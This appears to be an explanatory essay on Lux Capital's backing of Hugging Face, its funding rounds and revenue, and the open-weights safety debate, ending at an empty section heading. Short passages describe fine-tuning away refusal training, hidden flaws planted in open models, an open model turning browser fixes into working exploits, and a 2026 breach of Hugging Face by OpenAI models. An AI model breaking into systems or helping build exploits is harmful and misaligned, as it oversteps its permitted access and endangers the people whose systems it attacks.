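# Lux Capital's investment in Hugging Face and its bet on open-source AI

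## From chatbot to language software: the 2019 investment

In December 2019 Lux Capital, a New York venture capital firm, led a $15 million investment in Hugging Face, a small company that had begun with a chatbot for teenagers and was turning to free software for working with language. Lux invested again in later rounds, and in September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (2026). By then developers used Hugging Face's website as a shared store of open AI models, so Lux had in effect backed the side that favors openness in a long argument about whether AI developers should publish what they build.

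Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and reuse under its licence. Running an AI model also requires its weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, even if its makers keep the training data and code private. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only send requests to the owner's service.

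### Lux and how a venture round works

Peter Hébert, Robert Paull and Josh Wolfe founded Lux in 2000, and the firm leans towards science and defence. It backed Kurion, which helped clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima, and the drone maker Anduril. Four months before the Hugging Face announcement, Lux had raised $500 million for early-stage companies and $550 million for more mature ones (Marinova, 2019, *Lux Capital Raises More Than $1 Billion Across Two New Funds*). The funds' outside investors, known as limited partners, were foundations, university endowments and technology billionaires. A code library for text seems less ambitious than the neural interfaces and nuclear energy in that portfolio, but Brandon Reeves, who led the deal, looked for companies in open-source infrastructure and machine learning, as Lux noted in *Lux Expands and Grows*.

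A venture firm invests in a company by buying new shares in a round. In a priced round, the investor pays a fixed sum for a fixed portion of the company (Sparks, *Rounds*). The Series A is usually the first priced round, followed by Series B, C and D. According to the Open University's *The Role of the Lead Investor*, one investor leads the round by proposing the terms and normally investing the most, and smaller investors tend to accept the terms it negotiates. The lead often gets a board seat. Carta's *Series A funding* (2026) estimates that lawyers need another six to eight weeks to close the deal after both sides sign a term sheet.

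A funding round's valuation is the price it puts on the whole company, and a "post-money" valuation includes the new cash. The new investors' share is the sum they invest divided by the post-money valuation. If a company raises $15 million at $75 million post-money, the new investors own 20%. A founder who held 40% before the round now holds 40% of the remaining 80%, or 32%. Investors call this reduction dilution, and it happens to every existing shareholder, including the Series A investors, whenever the company issues more shares.

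Lux's announcement gave no valuation for Hugging Face. Series A investors usually take between 10% and 30% of a company, according to Carta, which would put Hugging Face's valuation between $50 million and $150 million. This range is rough because Carta is describing the 2026 market. Lux's own stake cannot be calculated from it because several investors shared the $15 million round.

### A chatbot for teenagers

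Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond, two Frenchmen in New York, started Hugging Face in 2016. They took an online Stanford engineering course and formed a study group of about three dozen people for it, Eifling writes in *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile published by Sequoia, which later invested in the company. One member, Thomas Wolf, a scientist turned patent lawyer who played in a band with Chaumond, became the third founder. The New York firm Betaworks accepted the company into its 2016 programme for chatbot startups and was its first investor, as Betaworks head Borthwick recalls in *Hugging Face + Nvidia* (2026).

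Most chatbots of the time did one narrow job, such as reporting the weather. Delangue found Siri and Alexa "extremely boring" and wanted a program that could chat about anything. When the app launched in 2017, he described it in a comment on Product Hunt as an AI meant "not to be useful or accurate but to be fun and emotional". He also announced $1.2 million from investors including Betaworks and the basketball player Kevin Durant. During six months of quiet testing, a few thousand teenagers had exchanged more than a million messages with the app, and over 30% of users had expressed some attachment to it, with phrases like "I love you".

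The founders intended to stay in this business. Delangue said the AI friend would be their focus "for the next few years" in an interview for VentureBeat's *Hugging Face launches app to be your AI friend*. By the end of 2017, users had exchanged more than 20 million messages with it, as Delangue wrote in *Becoming friend with an artificial intelligence* (2017). In July 2018, about four months before the change of direction, the company claimed over 200 million messages, and more than a million a day, in the press release *Hugging Face's artificial intelligence wants to become your artificial BFF* (2018).

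### The week after BERT

The change began in October 2018, when researchers at Google published a paper on BERT, a language model that uses the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. They trained it in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they hid some of the words in ordinary text and had the model guess them from the words on both sides. This requires no labelled data, but it takes a great deal of computing. In the second, fine-tuning, a developer trains the model a little further on a small set of labelled examples for one task. BERT needed only one additional output layer per task and set records on eleven tasks (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

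One organisation pays for pre-training once, and everyone else can fine-tune cheaply if they can get the weights. Google released BERT's code and weights in the week of 2 November. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) promised that users could train a state-of-the-art question-answering system in a few hours on a single GPU, the type of chip most models run on. The code worked only with TensorFlow, Google's programming framework for neural networks. Many researchers used another framework, PyTorch, and could not easily use the code.

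Hugging Face's team rewrote BERT for PyTorch in less than a week. Both Borthwick and Eifling give this timing, and it is supported by a Chinese newsletter's repost of the project's description on 6 November, AINLP's *pytorch-pretrained-BERT* (2018), which is also the best record of the work. The team reproduced Google's model operation by operation so that the original weights would still fit, and wrote a script to convert Google's file to PyTorch's format. They then ran both versions on the same text and compared their internal values layer by layer. The differences had a standard deviation below one millionth. They left out pre-training for the time being because it needed Google's special chips. The team had made an expensive model usable in PyTorch without training a new one.

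The team then added other models to the same repository. In February 2019 it added the small version of GPT-2, a text generator from the AI company OpenAI, about a week after its release, as Synced (2019) reported. The team added support for TensorFlow in September, by which time the collection had been renamed Transformers.

Two investors have since explained why Hugging Face dropped a growing app for language software. Sequoia's Pat Grady once asked Delangue what had prompted the BERT release, and Delangue answered that it seemed like something many people would want to use. Borthwick writes that it was clear the product was "far bigger than a single chatbot". Both investors were looking back on a success, so the clarity may be partly hindsight. In 2019 Delangue himself said the reason was that companies wanted language technology for many purposes besides conversation.

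### What the library saved a developer

A bank wants to sort customers' messages by topic, such as lost cards, loans and complaints. Its staff label a few thousand old messages by hand, and a developer then loads a pre-trained model from the library in two lines of code. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes every model in the library as having the same three parts. A tokenizer cuts each message into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. The transformer turns those numbers into vectors that depend on context, so "bank" in "bank account" gets a different vector from "bank" in "river bank". A small final layer, the "head", converts the vectors into one score per topic, and the message is assigned to the topic with the highest score.

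The head is the only one of these parts that starts untrained. Fine-tuning adjusts both the head and the model's pretrained weights until the scores match the labels. Even in 2018, this took less than ten minutes on one GPU in the original project's example, which trained BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Because the models share one interface, a developer can switch to a better one by changing the name in the loading command and keeping most of the other code.

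Lux put the saving at days to weeks of work and "hundreds of thousands of dollars in compute resources". The second figure somewhat overstates the library's contribution. It makes sense only in comparison with the cost of pre-training a model from scratch, and Google had already paid to pre-train BERT and given the weights away. Hugging Face added the real work of porting, testing and maintaining dozens of models behind a single interface. Delangue complained to VentureBeat that the technology giants sold inflexible "black-box" language services and published research code that was hard to use and that nobody maintained. BERT's own repository had not had a release since May and had 27 contributors, against about 200 for Transformers.

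### The Series A and Reeves's case for it

Lux led the $15 million round and Reeves joined the board. Betaworks and the venture firm A.Capital also invested, as did several angel investors, who put in their own money: Durant again, Salesforce chief scientist Richard Socher, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Hugging Face had 15 employees. Delangue said in an interview for AlleyWatch's *Hugging Face Raises $15M For its Open-Source Natural Language Processing Platform* that it had no revenue. He said the process was competitive and that he turned down better-established Silicon Valley firms, partly because Lux was in New York. Investors who understood both the science and open source had been hard to find.

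Reeves set out his reasons in Lux Capital's *Our Investment in Hugging Face*, beginning with computer vision. In September 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the progress that followed sped up work on self-driving cars and opened markets worth billions in specialised chips. Language had lagged behind, but Reeves thought that BERT and GPT-2 might be its "ImageNet" moment, and noted that Google had just put BERT into its search engine. The market for language software ought to be larger too, since nearly all professions deal with text and few deal with images. Models were also changing fast and becoming a burden to run, which gave companies a reason to have someone else package them.

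The rest of his case was adoption. Developers had installed the library over a million times and given it about 19,000 stars, which are roughly public bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. More than 1,000 companies were using it in their products, and Delangue could name Microsoft's Bing and the British bank Monzo among them. The company count is better evidence than the stars or installs, because a star takes one click and automated systems reinstall a package every time they run their tests, although the count presumably came from Hugging Face. None of this shows that anybody would pay for the library, whose Apache 2.0 licence lets companies use it commercially for free. Carta lists growing revenue and healthy margins per customer among the things Series A investors look for, and Hugging Face could offer neither. Lux was betting that if enough developers depended on the software,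 a business would develop later.

Borthwick dates Lux's arrival to the summer of 2019, some months before the announcement. If he is right, Lux committed before some of the adoption that Reeves cited. But he also says the venture firm Addition joined that summer, and Slator's *Hugging Face Raises USD 40m for Natural Language Processing Platform* reports that Addition led the round of March 2021, so he was probably compressing the timeline.

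Reeves did not discuss the risks of releasing models openly, though they were being debated at the time. OpenAI had at first published only the small version of GPT-2, to guard against misuse, and Hugging Face had added that version to its library. Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had now invested in Hugging Face alongside Lux. Deena Shakir, a new partner at Lux, did address ethics that year, telling Marinova that investors were responsible for helping to foster ethical standards in young companies. Because investment announcements are promotional, Reeves's omission is weak evidence of what he or his partners thought, and Lux's later statements are a better guide.

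### The forecast against what followed

Reeves ended by predicting that Hugging Face would be the "de facto technology and API" for software that reads or writes text, and that "every developer" would rely on it. An API is the fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The predictions about the technology and the API turned out differently.

On "technology" he was largely right, at least for open models. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), installs rose from 20,000 a day in late 2020 to more than 3 million a day five years later, and the number of model designs in the library grew from 40 to over 400. By mid-2026 pepy.tech's *transformers* page showed 2.3 billion downloads, but that figure includes automated traffic and is not a count of people. Stronger evidence is that developers of competing and complementary tools, including vLLM and Apple's MLX, treat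 the library's code as the reference version of a model. Eric Hartford, who publishes open-weight models and is wary of the sale to Nvidia, told Forlini that Transformers was "the gatekeeper for model releases."

OpenAI's API became the standard after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers built many of their tools around its request format, as Modular's *OpenAI-compatible API* describes. In February 2024, Hugging Face made its own model-serving software accept requests in that format, so that a customer could move from an OpenAI model to an open one by changing little more than the address and the access key (Hugging Face, 2024). Version 5 of Transformers includes a server that also accepts these requests.

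The split probably arose because Reeves was writing when developers could download a leading language model. BERT came in sizes of 110 million and 340 million parameters, and the smaller one could be fine-tuned on a single chip. Once the strongest models were closed, developers who wanted to use one had to go through its owner's service and learn its owner's format. They did not need Transformers for this, so "every developer" was too broad a claim.

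Hugging Face did become a default, but in a role Reeves had not named. At the time of the sale to Nvidia, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, which represented Lux, called the company the industry's "de-facto repository of open-source models", referring to the Hub, the website where people share models and datasets.

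## The model hub and the funding rounds of 2021 to 2023

Suppose the bank's developer has trained a model to sort customers' messages by topic, and other banks could use it too. The developer can create a page for the model on the Hub, upload the weights and describe what the model does and what data it was trained on. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants back $235M round for open-source AI startup Hugging Face* (2023) divides such a page into the description, the code and a forum for users. If the licence allows it, a second bank can download the weights, fine-tune them on messages in Portuguese and upload the result to its own page without asking the first bank.

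PyTorch's traditional format for model weights can hide code that runs when someone loads the file, which makes it risky to open a stranger's file. According to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, Hugging Face designed a replacement, safetensors, that holds only numbers and so has no code to run. The Hub also hosts datasets and "Spaces", small applications in which visitors can try out a model.

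Each model uploaded to the Hub gives developers another reason to visit, and those visitors attract more model makers. Training a model is expensive, but the Hub puts it in front of developers for free, and the laboratory can still charge for a hosted version later. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, says this is why researchers upload, and notes that even OpenAI chose the Hub as the main channel for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The same cycle seems to be happening in robotics, where the number of datasets on the Hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025.

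Model makers get attention rather than money from the Hub. Hartford, the maker of the Dolphin model, told Forlini that he would be rich if he had a dollar for every download. The Hub also relies on someone else to pay for training, as the library did with BERT, and Contrary Research warned that developers of large models were increasingly keeping them private. Hugging Face responded by running BigScience, a project in which about 900 researchers trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and released it in July 2022. People had downloaded BLOOM more than 40,000 times by August, but it did not change the trend toward private models. The Hub still does not host Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main GPT models, an absence that the newsletter The State of AI calls "the business story".

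### What Hugging Face charges for

Anyone can post and download public models for free. In 2023 the company made its money from extras such as computing power and better customer support, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Hugging Face Valued at $4.5 Billion After Raising Funding* (2023). An individual subscription costs $9 a month, and a company account starts at $20 per user per month. To meet large firms' security needs, the business plans add a single company login, a log of who did what, and a choice of where the data is stored.

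Computing is the larger opportunity. Customers can pay Hugging Face by the hour to run a model on rented machines, at prices from about three cents for an ordinary processor to $80 for a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*. A cluster that runs all year brings in about $700,000, as much as some 6,500 individual subscriptions, though part of that covers the chips. The company also sells storage. In June 2026 the AI laboratory Arcee moved its files from Amazon to Hugging Face in a deal worth several million dollars.

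When Hugging Face passes a customer's request to an outside computing firm, it bills the customer at that firm's rate, with no markup. It earns referral fees when cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft deploy models from the Hub. Much of its early revenue came from consulting contracts, which it has since scaled back in favour of recurring revenue.

### Selling neutrality

A company that picks a model from the Hub can run it on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, or on its own machines. Hugging Face's Optimum library adapts models to chips from Nvidia, Intel and Amazon, and its Accelerate library lets the same training code run on different hardware. Customers can therefore switch more easily if a better model or a cheaper chip appears. This flexibility also reassures model makers, who would have less reason to upload to a site that a competitor controlled.

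Delangue made independence part of the pitch early. In VentureBeat's *Hugging Face triples investment in open source machine learning models*, published in March 2021, he said the new money would help the company act as a "counter-power" to the major clouds' AI services. He added that large technology companies had always shown interest in buying Hugging Face.

Two and a half years later he took money from several of those companies. He said the investment came with "no strings attached", in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face gets a $235M group hug led by Salesforce*. The size of the stakes partly supports him. The round bought about 5.2% of the company ($235 million divided by $4.5 billion), and at least nine investors shared it, including four competing chipmakers and two competing cloud providers, so none of them could have gained control this way. Hugging Face had moved from keeping its distance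 from the giants to balancing them against one another, which works only while none of them owns the company.

Hartford thought Transformers had always leaned towards Nvidia because most developers used Nvidia's chips, but he saw no improper incentive behind this before the sale.

### The three rounds

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Valuation | Lux's part | Models on the Hub | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
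| Series B | March 2021 | $40 million | Addition | Unknown | Joined | Thousands | Unknown |
| Series C | May 2022 | $100 million | Lux | $2 billion | Led | 100,000 | Under $10 million in 2021 |
| Series D | August 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce | $4.5 billion | Not named | 500,000 | About $30 million, annualised |

At the time of the Series B, Hugging Face had 30 employees and had been selling services to businesses for six months. It worked with more than 100 companies, including Bloomberg and Qualcomm, and a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had been cash-positive so far that year. Lux took part alongside A.Capital and Betaworks.

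Fourteen months later Lux led another round, joined by Sequoia, the investment firm Coatue and more than half a dozen existing backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Hugging Face raises $100M in funding at $2B valuation* (2022). Lux Capital's *The emoji helping the machine learning community learn faster* described the Hub as already as central to machine learning as GitHub is to software, reported that 10,000 companies were working on it, and made an ethical case for the company. Reeves stayed on the board.

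Most of the Series D investors were technology companies, namely Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and IBM. The venture firm Sound Ventures also invested. Delangue said he had not been planning to raise money, but the company had met its annual targets before the summer and outsiders were interested. The company gave its valuation as $4.5 billion, while VentureBeat reported $4 billion. The count of 500,000 models also comes from the company. SiliconANGLE reported 120,000 that same week, which may be an old number or may leave out private models.

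Lux led the Series A and the Series C, joined the Series B, and probably did not invest in the Series D. No published list of Series D investors includes it, and SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026) calls it an earlier investor. But Bloomberg's list ends with "and others", so Lux could have bought a small amount. Lux has not published how much it invested in any round, what share of the company it held, or whether it sold any shares. If it bought nothing in the Series D, the round would have diluted its stake only slightly. A 10% stake, for example, would have fallen to about 9.5%.

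### Which revenue figures to believe

Hugging Face is private and does not publish accounts, and estimates of its revenue differ by a factor of two or more. Contrary Research estimates about $10 million for 2021, $15 million for 2022, $70 million for 2023 and $130 million for 2024. The $70 million matches Sacra's original estimate of annual recurring revenue at the end of 2023. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of income a company expects to repeat, such as subscriptions, and normally excludes one-off work.

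Sacra has since halved that estimate and now puts recurring revenue at $35 million at the end of 2023, $53 million a year later and $81 million at the end of 2025. The lower figures fit better with a July 2026 interview from the venture firm a16z, *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), which discussed the company "surpassing $100 million" in annual recurring revenue. That would be an odd milestone for a company that had taken in $130 million two years earlier. If Contrary Research counted one-off consulting, that might explain part of the gap, but more likely the $130 million figure is too high.

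At the time of the sale, Hugging Face's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was reported at about $150 million. The State of AI traces this figure to The Information, and The Next Web attributes the revenue to cloud services, storage and subscriptions. Two months earlier, the figure was about $100 million. Monthly revenue therefore rose from roughly $8.3 million to $12.5 million, and a few large computing or storage contracts could account for the increase. If those customers left, Hugging Face might not earn $150 million in any actual year.

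Usage grew much faster than revenue. By September 2026 the Hub had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies used it, according to Nvidia figures cited in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision* (Estrada, 2026). Very few of those companies were large paying customers. Contrary Research reports just over 2,000 paying enterprises in June 2025. Bloomberg reports 10,000 paying customers in 2023, presumably because its count includes individuals and small teams.

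### Did the price run ahead of the business?

The ratio of valuation to revenue is a rough measure of how expensive each round was. The Series D valuation of $4.5 billion was 150 times revenue, based on Sacra's revised estimate of $30 million in August 2023. The Cognitive Revolution's *How Hugging Face raised $235M*, a podcast recorded at the time, gives the same ratio, and a person with knowledge of the deal told The Information that it was above 100. The Series C valuation was higher still relative to revenue, at more than 200 times the previous year's figure. A later article in The State of AI describes a ratio in the twenties as ordinary for infrastructure that a whole industry depends on.

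On those numbers, the investors were paying in advance for many years of growth. Sacra estimates that revenue grew by about 50% a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would have taken five years for the Series D valuation to equal 20 times revenue. Amazon and Nvidia, which both bought shares in 2023, were also among the main customers, according to Sacra. They may have had reasons other than expected profits to spend money with Hugging Face and to accept a high price for its shares.

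The investors argued that it was too early to judge the company by its revenue. Sequoia Capital's Grady said the founders "prioritized adoption over monetization, which I think was correct", because they had a chance to become the GitHub of every branch of machine learning. The firm also argued that machine learning was becoming the default way to build technology, so the market would grow with it. There was also little sign of waste, as Delangue said in November 2025 that about half of the roughly $400 million the company had raised was still unspent. He later said it was "close to profitability", according to Channel Insider's *Hugging Face Reportedly Fields Acquisition Interest at $13B*.

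For most of the period, the revenue figures supported the sceptics. At the end of 2025, the Series D price was still about 56 times revenue. A jump in revenue in summer 2026 lowered that multiple to 30 and the Series C multiple to 13. Nvidia's offer, at about 86 times revenue, gave investors in both rounds a paper profit but did not settle whether the business had caught up with the prices they paid. Estrada reads the offer as a price for Hugging Face's position in open-source AI more than for its current sales. Reeves had hoped for more, because he thought the company could be worth $50 billion to $100 billion. The sale price is about a quarter of the lower figure.

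## What Lux says about open models and their risks

Reeves did not mention the risks of open models when he announced the first investment in 2019. Lux has since discussed them in an essay, testimony to Congress, interviews and quarterly letters. Its argument has changed with the audience, and open models either reduce or do not affect most of the dangers it names.

### Crichton's ethical case

In May 2022, Lux Capital published an essay by Danny Crichton, its research partner, announcing the Series C. He praised the Hub because any person or company could try out a model there and "remix" it. His example of good practice was BigScience, whose members could improve parts of BLOOM while it was still training. He also warned that when models are used in lending and medicine, a bank might refuse someone a mortgage because its model is biased against a group of people, or someone might identify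 the people whose health records are in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

Closed models can cause both harms. Open weights may help with the biased mortgage model, since outside researchers can test it directly. They may make the privacy problem worse, because models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data and anyone with the weights can search for those pieces for as long as they like. Crichton did not discuss either point or the deliberate use of models to do harm. He credited Hugging Face with considering ethics in all its product decisions but gave no example of a decision that this had changed.

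### Farshchi's warning to Congress

In June 2023, Shahin Farshchi, a general partner at Lux, testified before the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, Farshchi (2023) wrote that training one of the largest language models cost more than $100 million, and that the computing power had to come from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. When investors gave a startup billions to compete with those companies, much of the money therefore went back to them. He compared the situation to Standard Oil, and asked Congress to fund a national pool of computing and data for researchers and to offer incentives to would-be rivals.

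Farshchi cited open models as evidence that smaller companies could still compete. MosaicML, in which Lux had invested, had released MPT-7B, which he described as the most downloaded large language model in history. MosaicML gave its customers the entire model, so they could run it themselves and keep their data private. This partly answers Crichton's worry about health records, because a hospital that runs its own model does not have to send patients' files to anyone.

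Farshchi also expected leading AI companies to become more secretive to protect their lead, and he told Congress to be sceptical when they gave safety as the reason. This is Lux's most direct statement about safety and openness. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that profits from secrecy has a motive to exaggerate the danger of publishing, though the danger may still be real. A company can also be transparent without releasing its weights, by publishing test results and letting auditors in. Farshchi had his own interest in the policies he proposed, which would have helped the kind of company Lux funds. But he also described Fiddler AI, another Lux company, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems for bias and for "algorithms going rogue", so he did not treat safety as a mere pretext.

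### Wolfe on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with an open-weight model that cost a fraction of what its US rivals spent. Lux co-founder Josh Wolfe called DeepSeek a "grave national security threat" in a television interview, according to Bloomberg's *Venture Capitalist Wolfe Calls for More Investment to Combat DeepSeek ‘Threat’* (2025). He grouped it with the drone maker DJI and the video app TikTok, which he described as arms of the Chinese government rather than companies. He wanted more money for young scientists doing basic research, and immigration rules that would bring the best technical people to the United States and keep them there. The article does not report him calling for restrictions on open models, Chinese or American.

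Unlike TikTok's users, a firm that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines sends DeepSeek no data. It still has to trust that the training has not slanted the model's answers or planted a hidden flaw, which is hard to check. Wolfe's point about competitiveness is stronger than the comparison with TikTok, because a free Chinese model can take customers from American companies wherever it runs. That concern is in tension with Lux's investment, however, because a popular Chinese release brings visitors to the Hub just as an American one does.

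### Owning both sides

In the 2024 podcast episode *Lux Capital's Josh Wolfe on Investing in Robotics*, Wolfe told hosts Weisenthal and Alloway that open models were approaching the level of the big private ones and that the underlying models were becoming commodities. He expected robotics to have a mix of open and closed models, because somebody has to pay to collect the training data.

By the summer of 2025, Lux had turned this into an investment argument. Lux Capital's *Lux Q2 2025 Report* (2025) said that closed-model companies kept 50–70% of their revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, but quickly spent it, along with newly raised money, on training. Open models offered less revenue but performed "nearly as well" and were much cheaper to run. The report concluded that "smart money may own both sides."

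Lux has invested in both open and closed AI companies. Its open holdings have included Hugging Face, MosaicML and Together AI, which runs open models for customers on rented machines. Its closed holdings include Runway, which sells AI video tools, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent named Devin. Customers use both products through the companies' own services.

But the closed companies that Lux discussed in the letter were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none of them is among the holdings it listed there. The list is a selection, so Lux could have a small stake in one of them. Runway trains its own models, but Cognition mainly makes applications, and cheap open models can help a company like that because it can build on whichever model offers the best value and keep its own product closed.

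Many other venture investors are more exposed than Lux. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Wolfe had warned in Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2025 Report* (2025) that if an open model is good enough, the closed laboratories may never earn back what they are spending on data centres. Lux could bear that outcome and might welcome it.

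Wolfe's next letter is hard to reconcile with Farshchi's 2023 testimony. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q4 2025 Report*, he wrote, "Concentration is capitalism's secret success," and dismissed worries about capital, power and wealth gathering in fewer hands. The two men were discussing slightly different things. Wolfe argued that inventions start with a few people and that competition then makes them cheap and common. Farshchi feared that this second stage would not arrive in AI, because three companies controlled the computing power. Still, the letter would have surprised anyone who read the testimony as a statement of Lux's principles.

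In May 2026 Wolfe gave a new reason for holding Hugging Face. In Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026), he grouped it with Cognition, Together and the cloud-computing company Modal under an "edge-AI thesis". Edge AI runs on or near the device that uses it, such as a drone or a surgical tool, which may have to act before a distant server can reply. Wolfe wrote that a leading model takes 600 megawatts to train, while a human brain runs on 20 watts. He was betting that the next trillion dollars of value in AI would go to companies that find ways to do without the largest data centres.

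Open weights suit this plan because a drone maker needs a model's weights to install it, but Wolfe did not make the connection. The four companies fit the thesis only loosely. A year earlier, Lux had praised Together for its speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are data-centre hardware, and Hugging Face itself rents out clusters of Nvidia chips. Flourish, which Lux incubated to build AI that learns more like a brain does, is a much better example. Nvidia, the leading supplier of chips for large data centres, agreed to buy Hugging Face less than four months after the letter.

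Lux Capital's *Meet the people behind lux* shows that the May letter was still the newest item on the firm's news page at the end of August. So Lux had published nothing there about the dispute over open weights that began in July, although its partners may have commented elsewhere.

### Releases that nobody can recall

If someone asks a closed model for help with a cyberattack, its owner can refuse, close the account, and fix whatever weakness let the request through. The makers of an open-weight model can also train it to refuse, but anyone with a copy of the weights can undo that training through fine-tuning, the same method a bank can use to adapt a model to its customers' messages. If the makers discover a serious danger after release, they can publish a safer version, but they cannot delete the copies people already have. This is the main objection to open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's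 chief executive, argues that it becomes more serious as models become more capable, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Lux did not address this objection in the essay, the testimony or the letters. It came closest in autumn 2025, when Wolfe wrote about biological weapons. He warned that AI models, open-source tools for genetic design and easier biomanufacturing were reducing the number of people needed to make one from hundreds of specialists to perhaps a few individuals with modest skills. Lux had just co-founded a company, Valthos, to detect and respond to such threats. Wolfe did not distinguish between open and closed models or suggest holding any back. He proposed developing countermeasures as quickly as the threats develop.

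Supporters of open weights made a similar argument the following July. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and the US government was considering how to respond. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models to find and fix weaknesses. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

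Amodei answered three days later. He denied wanting a ban on open weights and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doubted that defence would keep up in every field. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even if everything went well. Wolfe's hope for fast countermeasures depends on closing this gap, and a startup founded in 2025 is weak evidence that it can be closed.

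The signatories had a stronger case in computer security, where a defender can repair a flaw in hours, but even there the attacker can have the advantage. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* featured a study of browser security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had already repaired the flaws, so a stronger model would have helped them only if it had got the repairs to users sooner. A closed model might have had the same ability, but its owner could have watched for such requests and blocked them.

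The breach of Hugging Face that July supports both sides. The models that broke in belonged to OpenAI, so keeping their weights private had not made them safe. But as Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Hugging Face knew whom to hold responsible. It would not have known this if the attacker had been running an anonymous copy of an open model.

Artzi, a Cornell computer scientist who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest has kept the debate shallow. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Academics, Artzi included, need open models for their research. Lux also has an interest, as an investor in the largest site for sharing open models.

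### Who signed the letter

Lux was not among the original 25 signatories, and it had not joined by 3 August, when Microsoft counted more than 270. Other venture firms did sign, including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Emergence Capital. But Sequoia, Coatue, Addition and Betaworks, which also backed Hugging Face, had not signed either, so Lux's absence is little evidence of private doubts. Lux may have left signing to its companies, since Hugging Face, Together, Modal, Cognition, Runway, Sakana AI and Databricks all signed.

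Their signatures are not strong evidence either. OpenAI and Google signed the letter while keeping their best models closed, and Runway and Cognition sell closed products. Such companies give up little by supporting other people's right to publish weights, and they may get cheaper models to build on.

### Are open models "nearly as good"?

Lux justified its investment in open-source AI partly by claiming that open models performed nearly as well as closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of model ability. It at one point estimated that the best open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of three months, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For the period since January 2026, it estimates an average lag of four months, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By this measure Lux was roughly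 right, though the gap has since widened a little.

Other evidence supports the claim less well. A 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its ability. The private tests are therefore probably the better guide. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and Wolfe gave his warning. Lux made its claim about six months later.

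How much the lag matters depends on the task. For sorting a bank's messages, a model from last winter is good enough, and an open one is far cheaper. But closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up", as Interconnects puts it. Open models may also be catching up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Artzi notes that if the accusations are true, the closed laboratories have been covering part of the cost of developing open models.

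Lux's examples of open models have held up less well than its estimate. It named Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral as the open alternatives, but by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Lux's bet on open models therefore relies on models from China, whose AI companies Wolfe had called a threat. If the US government restricted those models, Together and Hugging Face would lose some of the strongest ones they offer.

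A smaller gap between open models and the best closed ones strengthens Lux's investment argument, but it also makes the objection to open weights more pressing because everyone gets less warning of dangerous abilities. Suppose a closed laboratory finds that its newest model can help with a biological attack. It can restrict the model, but if open models are four months behind, governments and defenders have about four months before a similar ability may be available in weights that nobody can recall. Amodei expects a biological defence to take years.

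## The 2026 security breach and the sale to Nvidia

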